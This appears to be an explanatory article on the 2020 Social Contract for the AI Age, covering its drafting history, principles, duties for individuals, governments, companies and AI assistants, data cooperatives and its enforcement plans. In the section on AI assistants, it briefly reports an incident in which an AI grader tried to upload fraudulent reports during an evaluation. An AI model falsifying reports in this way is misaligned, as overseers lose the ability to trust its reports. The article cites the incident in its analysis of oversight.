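# The Social Contract for the AI Age (Boston Global Forum, 2020)

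## What is the Social Contract for the AI Age, and how was it written?

The Social Contract for the AI Age, dated 9 September 2020, is a policy document of a few pages on how societies should govern artificial intelligence (AI), data and the internet. It divides rights and duties among five "power centers": individuals, governments, businesses, civil society and AI assistants, meaning AI systems that serve users and help people comply with agreed standards. It also proposes a United Nations convention on AI and an alliance of democracies to enforce the contract. The Boston Global Forum (BGF), a think tank, initiated the document, which is a proposal with no legal force.

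Ten people signed *Social Contract for the AI Age* (Dukakis, Vīķe-Freiberga and colleagues, 2020). The first two listed are Michael Dukakis, a former governor of Massachusetts who ran for US president in 1988, and Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga, a former president of Latvia. The others are Vint Cerf of Google, who helped design the internet's basic protocols; Zlatko Lagumdzija, a former prime minister of Bosnia and Herzegovina; Nguyen Anh Tuan, BGF's chief executive; Nazli Choucri and Alex Pentland of MIT; Thomas Patterson and David Silbersweig of Harvard; and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). The affiliations identify the signatories, and the text does not commit Google, MIT or Harvard to anything.

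The ten signatories are also the authors. The Michael Dukakis Institute's launch page, *The Social Contract for the AI Age, completed and officially launched* (2020), lists them as "co-authors", and MIT's online repository also credits the work to Dukakis and colleagues.

### The organizations behind it

BGF was founded in 2012 by Dukakis, Patterson, the Harvard professor John Quelch and Nguyen, who had earlier started the Vietnamese online newspaper VietNamNet, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *About Michael Dukakis Leadership Fellow Program*. The institute, BGF's sister body, officially opened in September 2017 to train leaders in technology and to work on cybersecurity and AI, according to its *History and Mission*.

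The document came out under the name of the AI World Society (AIWS), the two organizations' program of proposals for governing AI. Dukakis traces AIWS to a 2017 meeting at his home, as Weldon (2025) reports in *Boston Think Tank Brings Ethical AI Principles into Governance, Finance, Banking*. A new social contract is one of the aims in its mission statement.

The outside partner was the World Leadership Alliance-Club de Madrid, a forum of former democratic presidents and prime ministers that now has more than 130 members from over 70 countries. Vīķe-Freiberga was Club de Madrid's president in 2019, when BGF gave her its World Leader for Peace and Security Award.

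Seven of the ten signatories had ties to the organizers, so the signature list is weak evidence of outside support. Dukakis, Nguyen, Choucri, Patterson and Silbersweig all sat on the institute's founding board. Pentland co-founded the AIWS Innovation Network, according to Boston Global Forum's *Artificial Intelligence World Society*, and an October 2020 policy brief lists Rotenberg as affiliated with the institute.

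### The idea of a social contract

In political philosophy, a social contract is an agreement, usually an imagined one, by which people accept common rules and an authority to enforce them. Philosophers use the idea to test whether power is legitimate. On this view, a government has a claim to obedience if the people under it agreed to its power or would have had good reason to. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that life without government would be a war of all against all, so people would do well to submit to a sovereign with almost unlimited power. About four decades later, John Locke argued that people have natural rights to life, liberty and property, that they set up governments to protect those rights, and that they may replace a government that violates them. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that sovereignty belongs to the people as a whole, who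 stay free because they obey laws they have made themselves.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls turned the social contract into a thought experiment about fairness. He asked what basic rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own class, talents or beliefs. Since any of them might turn out to be poor, they would have a strong reason to protect whoever ends up worst off rather than rig the rules for the rich.

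Nguyen and Pentland (2019) drew on the social contract tradition in *AI World Society Social Contract 2020 as Framework for Peace and Security*, their address to a Club de Madrid conference on 21 October 2019. They named Hobbes and Locke and, like Rawls, whom they did not name, asked which power arrangements a rational person would accept without knowing whether they would be among the many subject to coercive power or the few who wield it.

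According to The Social Contract for the AI Age, the social contract first set limits on government, such as the rule of law, the separation of powers and the right to due process. Industrial society then added duties for government. The United States pioneered free public schooling in the early 19th century, Europe led on universal health care, and minimum wages, unemployment pay and pensions followed. The document argues that digital technology calls for a similar revision. As examples of the danger, it cites China's use of facial recognition for political control and the use of personal data by Facebook, Google and other platforms to influence what people buy.

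The analogy with industrial society is reasonable, but the philosophy supports the proposals less than it seems to. Nguyen and Pentland never applied Rawls's test to their own proposals, so the talk contains a list of rules but no argument that someone ignorant of their position would choose them. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau also describe a contract among individual people that creates a government, whereas here the parties include governments, companies and software. It is hard to picture a government choosing rules without knowing that it is a government. Nguyen and Pentland's proposal is closer to the separation of powers, since their "fundamental assumption" is that the five centers must each check and balance the others.

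The September text no longer includes the Rawlsian question. It traces its idea to "the 18th century concept of a social contract", a date that fits Rousseau but not Hobbes or Locke, who wrote in the 17th century.

### From the first notes to the May draft

The project was a few months old when Nguyen and Pentland spoke in Madrid. A planning note, Boston Global Forum's *Background include thinking and ideas of thought leaders*, scheduled a first discussion for 13 July 2019. It called much of the existing talk of a new social contract, at the World Economic Forum and elsewhere, "pretty much misguided ranting". It proposed four topics: collective action and data rights, tax, digital money, and algorithms that function as law. The first topic included data cooperatives, in which people voluntarily pool their personal data and decide together how to use it. In the slides *Social Contract 2020*,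 Pentland (2019) put data beside labor and capital as a foundation of society and suggested treating it more like money, with continuous tracking and auditing.

Tax and digital money were no longer included by Madrid. Nguyen and Pentland asked for independent audits of automated decision systems, a connected device for every citizen and, "to the degree possible", citizens' ownership of their personal data. They also wanted AI assistants to meet preset standards, and some assistants to monitor other uses of AI. They noted that the five centers of power would become seven in the United States, where government has three branches. That probably explains why Boston Global Forum (2020) counted seven centers when it announced an online roundtable that February.

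Choucri presented a further version of the ideas at Harvard on 12 December 2019 and then wrote a paper, *Social Contract 2020: Toward Safety, Security, & Sustainability for AI World*. The paper came before the May draft, because the version posted with Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Social Contract 2020 contributes principles to shape a more peaceful, secure, and prosperous world* is dated 21 January 2020. Two other copies have almost the same body but look later than the May draft, because their longer preface refers to events in April and June 2020. One is the undated copy on the institute's site, Choucri, in *Social Contract 2020*, and the other was published by UN Academic Impact, a United Nations program for universities, as Choucri (2020). Choucri may well have written the longer preface before those events too, since it places the April meeting at Harvard's Loeb House, while the Michael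 Dukakis Institute's *Aiws.Net Hosts the Policy Discussion on Transatlantic Approaches on Digital Governance* announced an online discussion for that date.

Choucri's paper is bolder than what followed. It rests on three principles: fairness and justice for all, responsibility for decisions, and the precautionary principle, which generally means taking care with a technology before its harms are certain. Choucri presents precaution as a support for innovation, not a push for regulation. The paper would have international organizations "create and manage a universal digital currency". Choucri also writes that technological innovation interacts with "the potential for a total loss of human control". The paper was visibly unfinished. Its six-entry list of participants includes AI innovators and analysts of ethics but omits AI assistants, which have duties of their own later in the paper. The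 sentence about basic rights that AI has "enhanced" still has a bracketed question mark after that word.

Choucri, Dukakis and colleagues (2020) published version 1.0 of the contract on 5 May in *A New Social Contract in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, under the heading "Framework for Social Contract 2020". Much of its opening comes word for word from Choucri's earlier paper. The seven authors left out the currency, the precautionary principle and the warning about control. They added a UN convention, a specialized UN agency and a Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance, and named eight countries that should be among its first members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, India, Australia and Japan.

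Six of the seven authors signed the final version in September. The seventh, Pham Trong Nghia, was a deputy director general at Vietnam's National Assembly Office, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Framework For Social Contract 2020* (2020). Going by the affiliations given, he was the only serving state official on either list. Vīķe-Freiberga, Cerf, Lagumdzija and Rotenberg joined for the final version. Boston Global Forum's *Professor Nazli Choucri* (2020) had already described the May draft as "officially launched", four months before the final version's own official launch.

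That post also quotes Choucri comparing the contract to TCP/IP, the protocols that let computers communicate over the internet. In this comparison, the contract would be a platform connecting governments, stakeholders and institutions. Both the May and September texts contain the comparison. It fits the contract's purpose better than its mechanism, because a computer has to follow TCP/IP to use the internet, but a government could ignore the contract and lose nothing unless others had already built something worth joining.

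### What changed by September

The September text has six principles, here in shortened form:

1. AI must respect fundamental human rights such as dignity, the rule of law and privacy.
2. AI systems need consideration from the standpoint of many stakeholders, for the individual and for society as a whole.
3. The contract is a basis for sustainable and inclusive development, and it applies the concept of a people-centered economy.
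4. The contract should be transparent and accountable, with policies that rest on trustworthy data. The metrics of the UN Sustainable Development Goals and the World Economic Forum's environmental, social and governance metrics should supply such data.
5. Communities must have control over their data.
6. Data literacy at all levels of society, together with open and trustworthy information, is the basis of a thoughtful society.

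Only the first two principles are about AI systems themselves. The others concern data or describe the contract's purpose. The first three rework principles from the May draft, and the last three are new. The May draft's fourth principle, that the contract would improve the prospects for "Smart Democracy" (defined as a democracy that makes extensive and appropriate use of AI), is no longer in the list but appears in the paragraph above it.

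| | Choucri's paper, January 2020 | May draft | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names on it | One author | Seven authors | Ten signatories |
| Principles | Three | Four | Six |
| Precautionary principle | Yes | No | No |
| Universal digital currency | Yes | No | No |
| Warning of a "total loss of human control" | Yes | No | No |
| Alliance of democracies | No | Yes, with eight founding countries | Yes, with no countries named |
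| Data cooperatives | No | No | Yes |
| Virtual city | No | No | Yes |

The new material on data appears to come from Pentland. The 2019 planning note had included data cooperatives, and in Madrid Nguyen and Pentland had compared collective action over data to the work of labor unions and credit unions. In an essay for the UN's 75th anniversary, Pentland (2020) again argued for such cooperatives and proposed measuring capitalism's performance by the Sustainable Development Goals. The people-centered economy, absent in May, probably came with Cerf's arrival, since the organizers credit the idea to him. The virtual city, AIWS City, was to be an all-digital community run on the contract's standards.

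Other edits made the text blunter in places and vaguer in others. The September version changed access to websites "recognized by governments of countries or not" to access "without restriction", and added a right to due process and a fair trial. The May draft had listed specific dangers of undisciplined AI, such as opaque decision-making, discrimination and control over private lives. September's text replaced these with risks to wellbeing and possibilities for "economic, political, social, and criminal exploitation". In Madrid, Nguyen and Pentland had wanted people to own their personal data, but by May this had become a right to "access and control", which the September version kept. It also dropped the eight countries without a stated reason, which left the alliance with no proposed founders.

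In October 2020 Choucri, Nguyen and Rotenberg published a brief on the contract for the Riga Conference (2020), an annual security meeting in Latvia. The brief brings back the precautionary principle, the universal digital currency and the warning about a total loss of human control, all of which were missing from the September text.

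## What does it ask of people, governments, companies and AI systems?

Part III of the September text has five lists, one for each power center. It gives individuals mostly rights, governments and companies mostly duties, and AI assistants three short clauses. Some of the rights have no matching duty. For instance, each person has a right to education, including training in the use and impact of AI, but no clause requires a government or anyone else to provide it.

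### Individuals and their data

Dukakis and colleagues put data near the top of the first list. Each person has a right to privacy, to "access and control over their own data", to manage that data alone or with others, and to withhold it from businesses. A secure digital identity should let people see and decide who uses their data. The text doesn't say who would issue this identity, or whether people could still use the internet anonymously.

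"Control" could mean a right to delete a record, to veto a particular use of it, or only to find out who holds it. "Their own data" is also unclear, because an email concerns both the sender and the recipient, and a genetic test reveals facts about siblings who never took one.

The right to withhold data is also narrower than it looks. A person can refuse to fill in a form, but companies still learn a good deal by recording what visitors click on, and they infer more from that. It is unclear whether a company may turn away customers who withhold their data. If it may, many people will hand over the data because they need the service.

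This right applies only to businesses. Individuals must pay "appropriate taxes" and, as in a census, give the state "critical personal information", subject to data protection. The Social Contract assigns nobody to decide which information is critical. The September text adds "voting for public officials" to the census example, but the wording is unclear and could mean either that people must vote or only that voters must register.

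### How a data cooperative works

The right to manage data collectively depends on data cooperatives, which civil society organizations have a duty to "enable". The contract's definition of them comes almost word for word from the MIT paper *Data Cooperatives* (Hardjono and Pentland, 2019). One of the paper's examples is ride-share drivers, who find it hard to compare their incomes across similar routes. If they pooled the records on their phones, they could see whether the company pays them evenly across a city.

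In the paper's design, the data stays where it is and the questions travel:

1. Each member keeps copies of their data in a personal data store, held at the cooperative or elsewhere. The member can add or remove data, or suspend access.
2. Someone with a question, either an outsider or the cooperative itself, submits an algorithm that would answer it.
3. The cooperative vets the algorithm for bias and privacy violations, explains its purpose in lay terms and asks members for permission to run it.
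4. The algorithm runs inside the data stores, and no raw data leaves them.
5. The questioner receives an aggregate answer, such as an average. An answer about one identifiable person needs that person's informed consent.

A member might give that consent when applying for a loan. The cooperative could then compute what the lender needs to know about the member's income and spending over five years, and sign a statement of the result. The statement would serve the same purpose as a credit report, except that the member would start the process and the statement would cover only that loan and soon expire.

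Members elect the cooperative's leaders and agree on its bylaws. The cooperative owes its members a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put their interests first.

Hardjono and Pentland thought cooperatives could spread quickly because US credit unions, nonprofit financial institutions owned by their members, already had almost 100 million members and shared much of their software. Pentland was less sure that credit unions would embrace the idea, saying they "are conservative", according to Boston Global Forum's *Professor Alex Pentland and ideas about cooperative data*. *Data Cooperatives* (2025), a later overview that shares its main title with the MIT paper, lists coordination, scale and member engagement as the main challenges. Scale matters because a cooperative of a few dozen drivers has little bargaining power.

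Small groups also have a privacy problem, even when only averages leave the data stores. As an illustration, suppose ten drivers earn an average of $20 an hour, and the cooperative publishes that figure. One driver leaves. The other nine, whose pay hasn't changed, average $19, and the cooperative publishes that too. Anyone can now work out what the leaver earned:

(10 × $20) − (9 × $19) = $200 − $171 = $29 an hour

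Both answers are aggregates, and a rule against publishing averages for fewer than five people would have allowed both. The driver lost privacy by leaving, which is what someone worried about privacy might do.

Hardjono and Pentland require answers that outsiders can't use to re-identify individuals, but they give no method for producing them. One common remedy is to add a small random error to each answer. If each average could be off by up to 50 cents, someone comparing the same two published figures could work out only that the driver who left earned between $19.50 and $38.50. The drivers would still know their average pay to within 50 cents. Someone who could ask the same question hundreds of times might cancel out the errors by averaging the answers, so the cooperative would also have to limit repeated questions. The contract requires no safeguards of this kind.

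The Social Contract for the AI Age has no rule for settling disputes over data between a community and its members. It gives individuals control over their data, and its fifth principle gives communities control over theirs, but much of a community's data is about its members. If a town wants to plan bus routes with its residents' location records and one resident objects, both can claim control over that resident's records under the contract.

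The MIT paper puts more emphasis on individual members than the contract does. It defines pooling as being for the benefit of "the membership of the group or community", while the contract leaves out "the membership of". The contract also doesn't mention the fiduciary duty. Even with that duty, the interests of the group and its members can differ. Hardjono and Pentland imagine a cooperative that learns from location data that some members neglect their health, then responds by "intervening" or negotiating discounts for them. Some members would welcome the discount but resent the intervention.

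### Free expression and its limits

The contract guarantees freedom of expression on the internet and access to any website "without restriction". It also bars individuals from "socially disruptive behaviors", such as hacking and spreading disinformation or online hate. Choucri and colleagues had already listed hacking and disinformation in the May draft, and the September version added online hate.

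These clauses can coexist, since most democracies protect speech but punish threats and libel. But that requires a definition of the forbidden speech and someone to apply it, and the contract has neither. It isn't clear whether a person who shares a false story in good faith has spread disinformation. The words "such as" also leave the list of disruptive behaviors open, so a government could add organizing a strike online and still claim to follow the contract. The accused would have the right to a fair trial, but the judge would have to decide what counts as an offense.

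The Social Contract also gives readers more freedom than writers. A state could not block a website full of hate, because everyone may visit any site, but it could pursue the people who write for it. This policy is defensible, at least when the state can reach the writers, but nothing in the text shows that the signatories intended it.

### What governments must do

The September text gives governments "a leading role", a change of emphasis from the Madrid talk, in which Nguyen and Pentland gave priority to empowering citizens "as opposed to government". Governments must pass laws to ensure that AI benefits society, help communities take control of their data, and build a "secure, stable, and trustworthy AI, data, and Internet ecosystem". Some form of that last phrase also appears in the lists for individuals, companies and civil society, but none of the lists defines it.

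Governments must also protect intellectual property "without undermining free access to the information commons", meaning knowledge open to all. The two aims conflict when, for example, a developer wants to train an AI system on copyrighted books, and the clause doesn't indicate which should take priority.

The promise of a safety net became vaguer between drafts. In May the safety net was for "citizens affected by AI", which suggests people who lose their jobs to it. In September it was for citizens "in a trustworthy AI, data, and Internet ecosystem", which could mean everyone or only those who already live in one. Neither version specifies a level of support or a way to pay for it.

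### Rewards, monitoring and social scoring

Two other clauses come close to a system for evaluating and rewarding people's conduct, which many of the contract's supporters would reject. The first tells governments to create incentives for people to use AI in ways that benefit society. Dukakis and colleagues suggest, for example, that a person's good work could be "recognized as value" and exchanged for money, products or services. The second, in the implementation section, calls for a system to "monitor and evaluate governments, companies, and individuals" by their contribution to upholding norms, common values and international laws. Both clauses were already in the May draft, which added that the United Nations and the international AI community would recognize the monitoring system. By September, they were to recognize the contract as a whole instead, and no one was named to run or oversee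 the monitoring system.

Social scoring means rating people on their general conduct and treating them accordingly. The *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a civil society declaration by The Public Voice, bans national governments from keeping a general-purpose score on their citizens or residents. In a memorandum explaining the ban, The Public Voice argued that a single score would determine a person's prospects in many areas of life. It also argued that competition and regulation might restrain a private company's scoring, but nothing would counterbalance a government's.

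The contract stops short of social scoring. It sets no score for individuals and no penalty for those who do badly, and it doesn't link the evaluations to the rewards. Many governments also reward good works without ranking anyone's character, for example by giving tax relief for charitable donations. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020) is good evidence that the signatories didn't have social scoring in mind. Dukakis wrote the foreword and Rotenberg edited the report. The foreword cites the Guidelines' call for a ban on social scoring, with China as the example, and discusses the Social Contract in the next paragraph.

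Still, a government that wanted to build a social scoring system could cite these clauses. To pay people for good works in general, it would have to record who did what and decide what each deed was worth. The state would then keep a running total for each person, based on conduct in many areas and spendable in many others. The organizers did propose two versions of a formula for their planned virtual city. Nguyen (2020) added social contributions to the traditional value of products, data and the like. Boston Global Forum's *Applying AIWS Values for Innovations at AIWS City* (2021) multiplied the two, so work with no recognized social contribution would have a value of zero.

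Such a scheme could still be harmful, or illegal in Europe, even if it penalized nobody. The European Union's AI Act has banned some social scoring since February 2025, and *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains how the European Commission interprets the ban. It covers AI systems that evaluate people over time on their social behavior or personal characteristics, if this leads to unfavorable treatment in an unrelated context or treatment out of proportion to the behavior. Being worse off than others counts as unfavorable treatment, even without any demonstrated harm. A city that used AI to rate residents' online conduct and moved the highest rated up the queue for housing could therefore break the law without fining anybody. It is hard to predict how regulators would treat a milder scheme, because they had announced no enforcement action under the ban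 when *Red Lines* was written.

The Social Contract for the AI Age would leave much less doubt if it included the Guidelines' one-sentence ban or limited its monitoring system to governments and companies.

### Audits and the duties of companies

To hold the powerful to account, the contract relies mainly on audits, which inspect how a system works and what it does. It requires governments' use of AI to be "easily auditable" and companies to "enable independent audits for transparency, fairness, accountability, and cybersecurity". Companies must also adopt common standards and data ownership rules, "with penalties for noncompliance".

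This is a sound idea, but to work it needs an auditor, a standard to audit against and a threshold for failure, and the contract specifies none of them. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's hiring software shortlists 30 percent of the men who apply and 24 percent of the women. The gap might reflect bias, a difference in the applicants' qualifications, or both, and the contract gives no way to tell whether the software has failed. The Public Voice conceded that there is "no simple answer" to what counts as unfair, but insisted that auditors could not settle the question by measuring outcomes alone.

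The September text also doesn't require anyone to carry out audits. Companies only have to enable them, so a company that did so would meet its obligation even if nobody ever audited it. In Madrid, Nguyen and Pentland had wanted governments to require audits. The text doesn't specify how large the penalties should be or give anyone the power to impose them.

Audits also do little to help a person challenge a single decision. The Universal Guidelines give people a right to know the factors and logic behind an AI decision about them, and a right to have a human make the final decision. The contract includes neither right, though it does promise "remediation for injustice". Someone turned down by a bank's software would need to find out why before they could seek that remediation.

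Companies should also use AI "to share wealth with individuals and communities", though The Social Contract for the AI Age doesn't specify how much or by what means. They will have incentives to trade only with companies and countries that uphold the contract.

### Civil society as a watchdog

Civil society organizations are to monitor governments and companies, help people who use AI, and take part in making the rules. Monitoring requires access to documents and systems, but the contract gives these organizations no right to either. They might be the independent auditors that companies must let in, but the text doesn't make that connection.

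The obligations of civil society organizations shrank as the drafts went on. Nguyen and Pentland wanted them to obey the same norms and laws as everyone else and to face penalties if they didn't. In May, Choucri and colleagues asked for "compliance" with norms, standards and laws. By September the organizations only had to "promote" them. These watchdogs are the only group of human institutions that the contract doesn't explicitly hold to its standards.

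### AI assistants as a party

When the Boston Global Forum presented its list of powers in September 2019, it stated that nobody had previously counted the business sector or AI assistants as concentrations of power (*New Concepts about Political Power in the Digital Age*, 2019). That can't be right about business, because only months earlier Hardjono and Pentland had described how citizens formed unions and cooperative banks as a counterweight to companies like Standard Oil and J.P. Morgan. Counting AI assistants was more unusual. Nguyen and Pentland explained in Madrid that assistants were included because they are a source of power "in their own right" and need regulation.

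Assistants should help people comply with standards, serve the broad interests of society and engage with the other power centers in "mutual support and supervision". An assistant might, for example, warn a shopkeeper that a planned use of customer data would break the rules. If the shopkeeper goes ahead anyway, the contract doesn't specify whether the assistant should refuse to help, alert a regulator or do nothing more. People would probably confide much less in an assistant that might report them.

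The supporting role is easier to defend than the supervising one. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Shared Wisdom* summarizes a later talk in which Pentland described an AI mediator for group discussions. The mediator sums up what people think and points out where they agree, without adding opinions or facts. The page reports that groups reached agreement "twice as effectively" with it, though this is the organizers' own account. Such a mediator needs no power over anyone, and participants can see if it sums up their views badly.

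A supervisor's mistakes are harder to spot. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an AI grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports on an evaluation. This and OpenAI's other published incidents from 2026 imply that AI agents need independent checks themselves and can't be the last line of supervision. In Madrid, Nguyen and Pentland had asked for assistants whose compliance others could check, but the September text leaves this out.

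The Social Contract for the AI Age instead proposes that "AI assistants should be governed by communities of users." This is appealing because an assistant would answer to the people it serves rather than to the company that sells it. But the company trains the software and runs the servers, and no clause requires it to give users a say in either. A "community of users" could be a town, the members of a data cooperative or millions of strangers with the same app. Having assistants supervise the people who govern them is also awkward. If a community of landlords controlled an assistant meant to flag discrimination against tenants, they could vote to make it flag fewer cases.

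Calling software a party to a contract also makes it less clear who is responsible when it does harm. An assistant can't consent to terms or pay compensation, so its duties are design requirements for its developers and operators, whom the contract doesn't name. The Universal Guidelines place primary responsibility on the institutions that fund, develop and deploy AI systems, and require institutions to terminate systems that humans can no longer control. The contract has no equivalent, so it isn't clear who could shut down a dangerous assistant if its users voted to keep it.

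## How was it to be enforced, and what exists today?

To enforce the contract, Dukakis and colleagues proposed that the United Nations set up a specialized AI agency and adopt a convention on AI, a treaty obliging "governments and others" to follow international rules. Outside the UN, a Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance would be "the global authority to enforce" the contract. In May, Choucri and colleagues had called the alliance a "global power". Dukakis and colleagues also proposed a code of ethics for AI developers and users, and Supply Chain 2020, a trading network of companies and countries that uphold the contract.

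The September text doesn't give either the UN or the alliance authority over the other. If the UN agency approved a government's face-recognition system and the alliance condemned it, the government wouldn't know which ruling applied. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so the convention could bind companies only through laws those states passed. The text mentions the code of ethics in a single line, without specifying its author, its contents or any penalty for breaking it.

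### The plan for the alliance

The organizers set out a fuller design in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *For discussion at the Democratic Alliance on Digital Governance Conference*, written for an online meeting on 1 July 2020. The alliance would maintain peace and security around the world, write international laws and enforce them. It would also deal with climate change, pandemics, cyberattacks and dictators. Five boards would share the work, with a sixth to coordinate them:

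- Governments would run the Executive Board.
- Companies would run the Industry Board.
- Civil society groups would run the Monitoring Board, which would supervise compliance and also create laws.
- National courts would run the Judging Board, with AI systems recommending how to settle disputes between countries, organizations and companies.
- An AI Assist Board would build the alliance's own AI systems.

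The monitors and judges were meant to check governments and companies, which is more than the contract itself offers. But voters would not have chosen the groups that made the laws, and a parliament seems unlikely to give those groups its powers.

The plan sorted 35 countries into three groups: the May draft's eight founders, now joined by the European Union (EU); 18 "innovative democracies", such as Estonia and Taiwan; and nine others, including Hungary and Singapore. South Africa was the only African country, and no Latin American country was included. Vietnam was also left out, although a Vietnamese official had helped write the May draft. The September text still calls on "all governments" to promote the alliance, including those that could not join it.

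China was a large part of the motive. Boston Global Forum's *Concept Notes for the Democratic Alliance on Digital Governance Conference* (2020) blamed the pandemic partly on the secrecy of China's leaders and called for a "China-independent global economic strategy". The conference speakers included co-chairs of the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China, which 18 lawmakers had formed less than a month before, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Democratic Alliance on Digital Governance Conference* (2020). The organizers wanted the new alliance to unite the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance, the OECD (an organization of mostly rich democracies), Boston Global Forum and several other groups. The concept notes left open how to set it up.

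### How the trade lever would work

The September text doesn't specify what incentive companies would have to trade only within Supply Chain 2020, and the size of that incentive matters a great deal.

Suppose a security camera maker earns $70 million a year in alliance countries and $30 million elsewhere. If the alliance shut out every company that traded with outsiders, the firm would give up the $30 million to keep the $70 million. If the figures were reversed, it would leave the alliance's market instead.

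Now suppose the alliance only imposed a tax that cost such companies a tenth of their profits there. The camera maker would lose $7 million by continuing to sell to outsiders and $30 million by stopping, so it would carry on. More generally, let *s* be the share of its profits that a firm earns inside the alliance, and *t* the fraction of those inside profits that it loses if it keeps trading with outsiders. Stopping pays when

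*t* × *s* > 1 − *s*, or equivalently *s* > 1 / (1 + *t*)

With full exclusion, *t* is 1 and the firm needs to earn more than half its profits inside. With the one-tenth tax, it needs to earn more than about 91 percent there, so the tax would sway only firms that earn little outside.

For a typical firm, *s* is roughly the alliance's share of the world market for the firm's product, so the pressure grows with each large economy that joins. Joining is hardest for the first members, because they would be asking their companies to give up most of their foreign customers. An alliance therefore needs several big economies at the start, but the September text names none.

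The sum also leaves out retaliation. Boston Global Forum complained in its concept notes that China used its market of more than 1.4 billion people "to pressure businesses". Supply Chain 2020 would have used the same tactic for different ends, and companies could have faced two blocs, each demanding that they stop doing business with the other. World Trade Organization rules also generally forbid members to discriminate among one another, so the alliance would have needed an exception, such as the one for national security.

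Small countries could do little with trade pressure and would mostly be its targets. At an event in April 2021, Trisha Ray of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, pointed out that smaller markets may lack the leverage to make technology giants share data (Carnegie Council, *Meaningful Inclusivity in Governing the AI Revolution*, 2021).

A less demanding option is to regulate only what companies sell inside the market, as the EU's AI Act does. The camera maker would have to meet the rules for cameras it sells in Europe, but it could keep its $30 million from elsewhere. *Transatlantic Approaches on Digital Governance* (Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum, 2020) reports that Alexander Stubb, a former Finnish prime minister, spoke of the EU's authority as a "regulatory superpower", and he seems to have had something like this in mind. This approach has less effect outside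 the market, but one large economy can adopt it without waiting for the others.

### Who agreed to the contract?

No government or electorate had agreed to the contract when the ten signatories signed it. A sitting president can commit a country to a treaty, usually after parliament approves it, but Vīķe-Freiberga had left office as president of Latvia in 2007. Lagumdžija's term as prime minister of Bosnia and Herzegovina had ended in 2002, so both could sign only for themselves.

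Supporters could reply that nobody signed Rawls's contract either. It rests on hypothetical consent, or what people would agree to if asked. Kim Campbell, a former Canadian prime minister, mentioned Rawls at the organizers' September 2020 conference when she spoke about the interests of those most affected.

Hypothetical consent can support much of what the contract promises. People who didn't know whether they would be dissidents, debtors or ministers would have good reason to want privacy, fair trials and audits of the powerful. That gives a government a reason to adopt those rules, and its citizens grounds to complain if it refuses.

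A hypothetical agreement can't give anyone the authority to impose its terms. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls in "The Original Position" (1973) that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. If a homeowner would have sold a house for $300,000 last year but nobody offered, a buyer can't arrive today with the money and demand the house. Hypothetical consent counts for more when nobody can ask for actual consent, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient. But an alliance that wants authority over governments and voters can ask them for their consent.

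The alliance also does badly on Rawls's test. The 35 countries on the organizers' list, plus the rest of the EU, held roughly a third of the world's population in 2020, more than half of it in India. Someone choosing rules without knowing their nationality would therefore have about a two-in-three chance of living outside the alliance, with no say in what it did. That person might well accept the alliance's privacy rules but refuse to let it enforce them.

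Supporters argue more convincingly that nobody consented to the present situation either. In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres described AI as an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent", according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance*. If companies deploy AI without asking the public, waiting for every government to agree leaves people living with decisions they never made. This is a strong reason for governments to regulate AI at home, where voters can remove them, but a weaker reason to let other countries' governments do it.

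### Objections from 2020 and 2021

Paul Nemitz, an adviser on justice at the European Commission, thought enforcement was the core question. According to Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum, he told the September 2020 conference that UN-level enforcement was a "noble hope" worth working for, but warned that there are very few examples of it in history. In their concluding remarks, the organizers supported a UN convention on AI but didn't explain how it would be enforced. Their alliance doesn't need UN agreement, so it has to find its own means of enforcement.

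Nam Pham, an assistant secretary in the Massachusetts government, set a harder condition at the same session, that the contract be enforceable on places and people "who do not share our values". The governments of such places are the least likely to ratify a convention or join an alliance. Pham hoped that better AI platforms would give people at risk a voice and thereby pressure their governments, but a government that blocks websites can block those platforms too. Of the contract's proposals, only the trade measures could penalize an unwilling government, and only if the alliance had a large enough market.

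An alliance of democracies could set rules for its members and conditions for selling to them. It could not make an outside government hold fair trials, though it could penalize one for refusing. It would also struggle to discipline its largest members. If the United States broke the rules, the others could punish it only by cutting themselves off from the market that gave the alliance most of its bargaining power. Countries without a vote would also have reason to call the alliance exclusive. Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that "a handful of countries or companies" cannot govern AI and that every nation needs a seat at the table, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

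Speaking about AI governance in general at the April 2021 event, Eileen Donahoe of Stanford University questioned the need for new principles. She argued that human rights law already has the status of international law and covers privacy, due process and free expression, so governments don't have to "start from scratch". This is a good objection to the contract's clauses that restate existing rights, but a weaker one to its newer material on data cooperatives and AI assistants. The September text partly adopts this approach by proposing that the UN extend human rights standards to AI. Human rights treaties also have the formal consent of many states, which the contract lacks. But they don't solve Nemitz's problem, because governments often violate them without penalty.

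Speaking before Donahoe at that event, Lagumdžija proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the Carnegie Council's record, he recalled that the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up an Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. The UN disbanded it six years later, amid the Korean War and the nuclear arms race, and the IAEA wasn't founded until 1957. By 2021 the IAEA had 171 member states. Lagumdžija hoped that an AI agency wouldn't take ten years to set up.

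This history partly answers Nemitz, because it shows that rival powers can build a shared agency even during a cold war. But the first attempt failed, and the process took 11 years. At that pace, an AI agency first proposed in May 2020 would open in 2031. Nuclear inspectors can count and seal physical material, whereas anyone with access to an AI model's files can copy them, so an AI agency might have to inspect data centers and chips instead.

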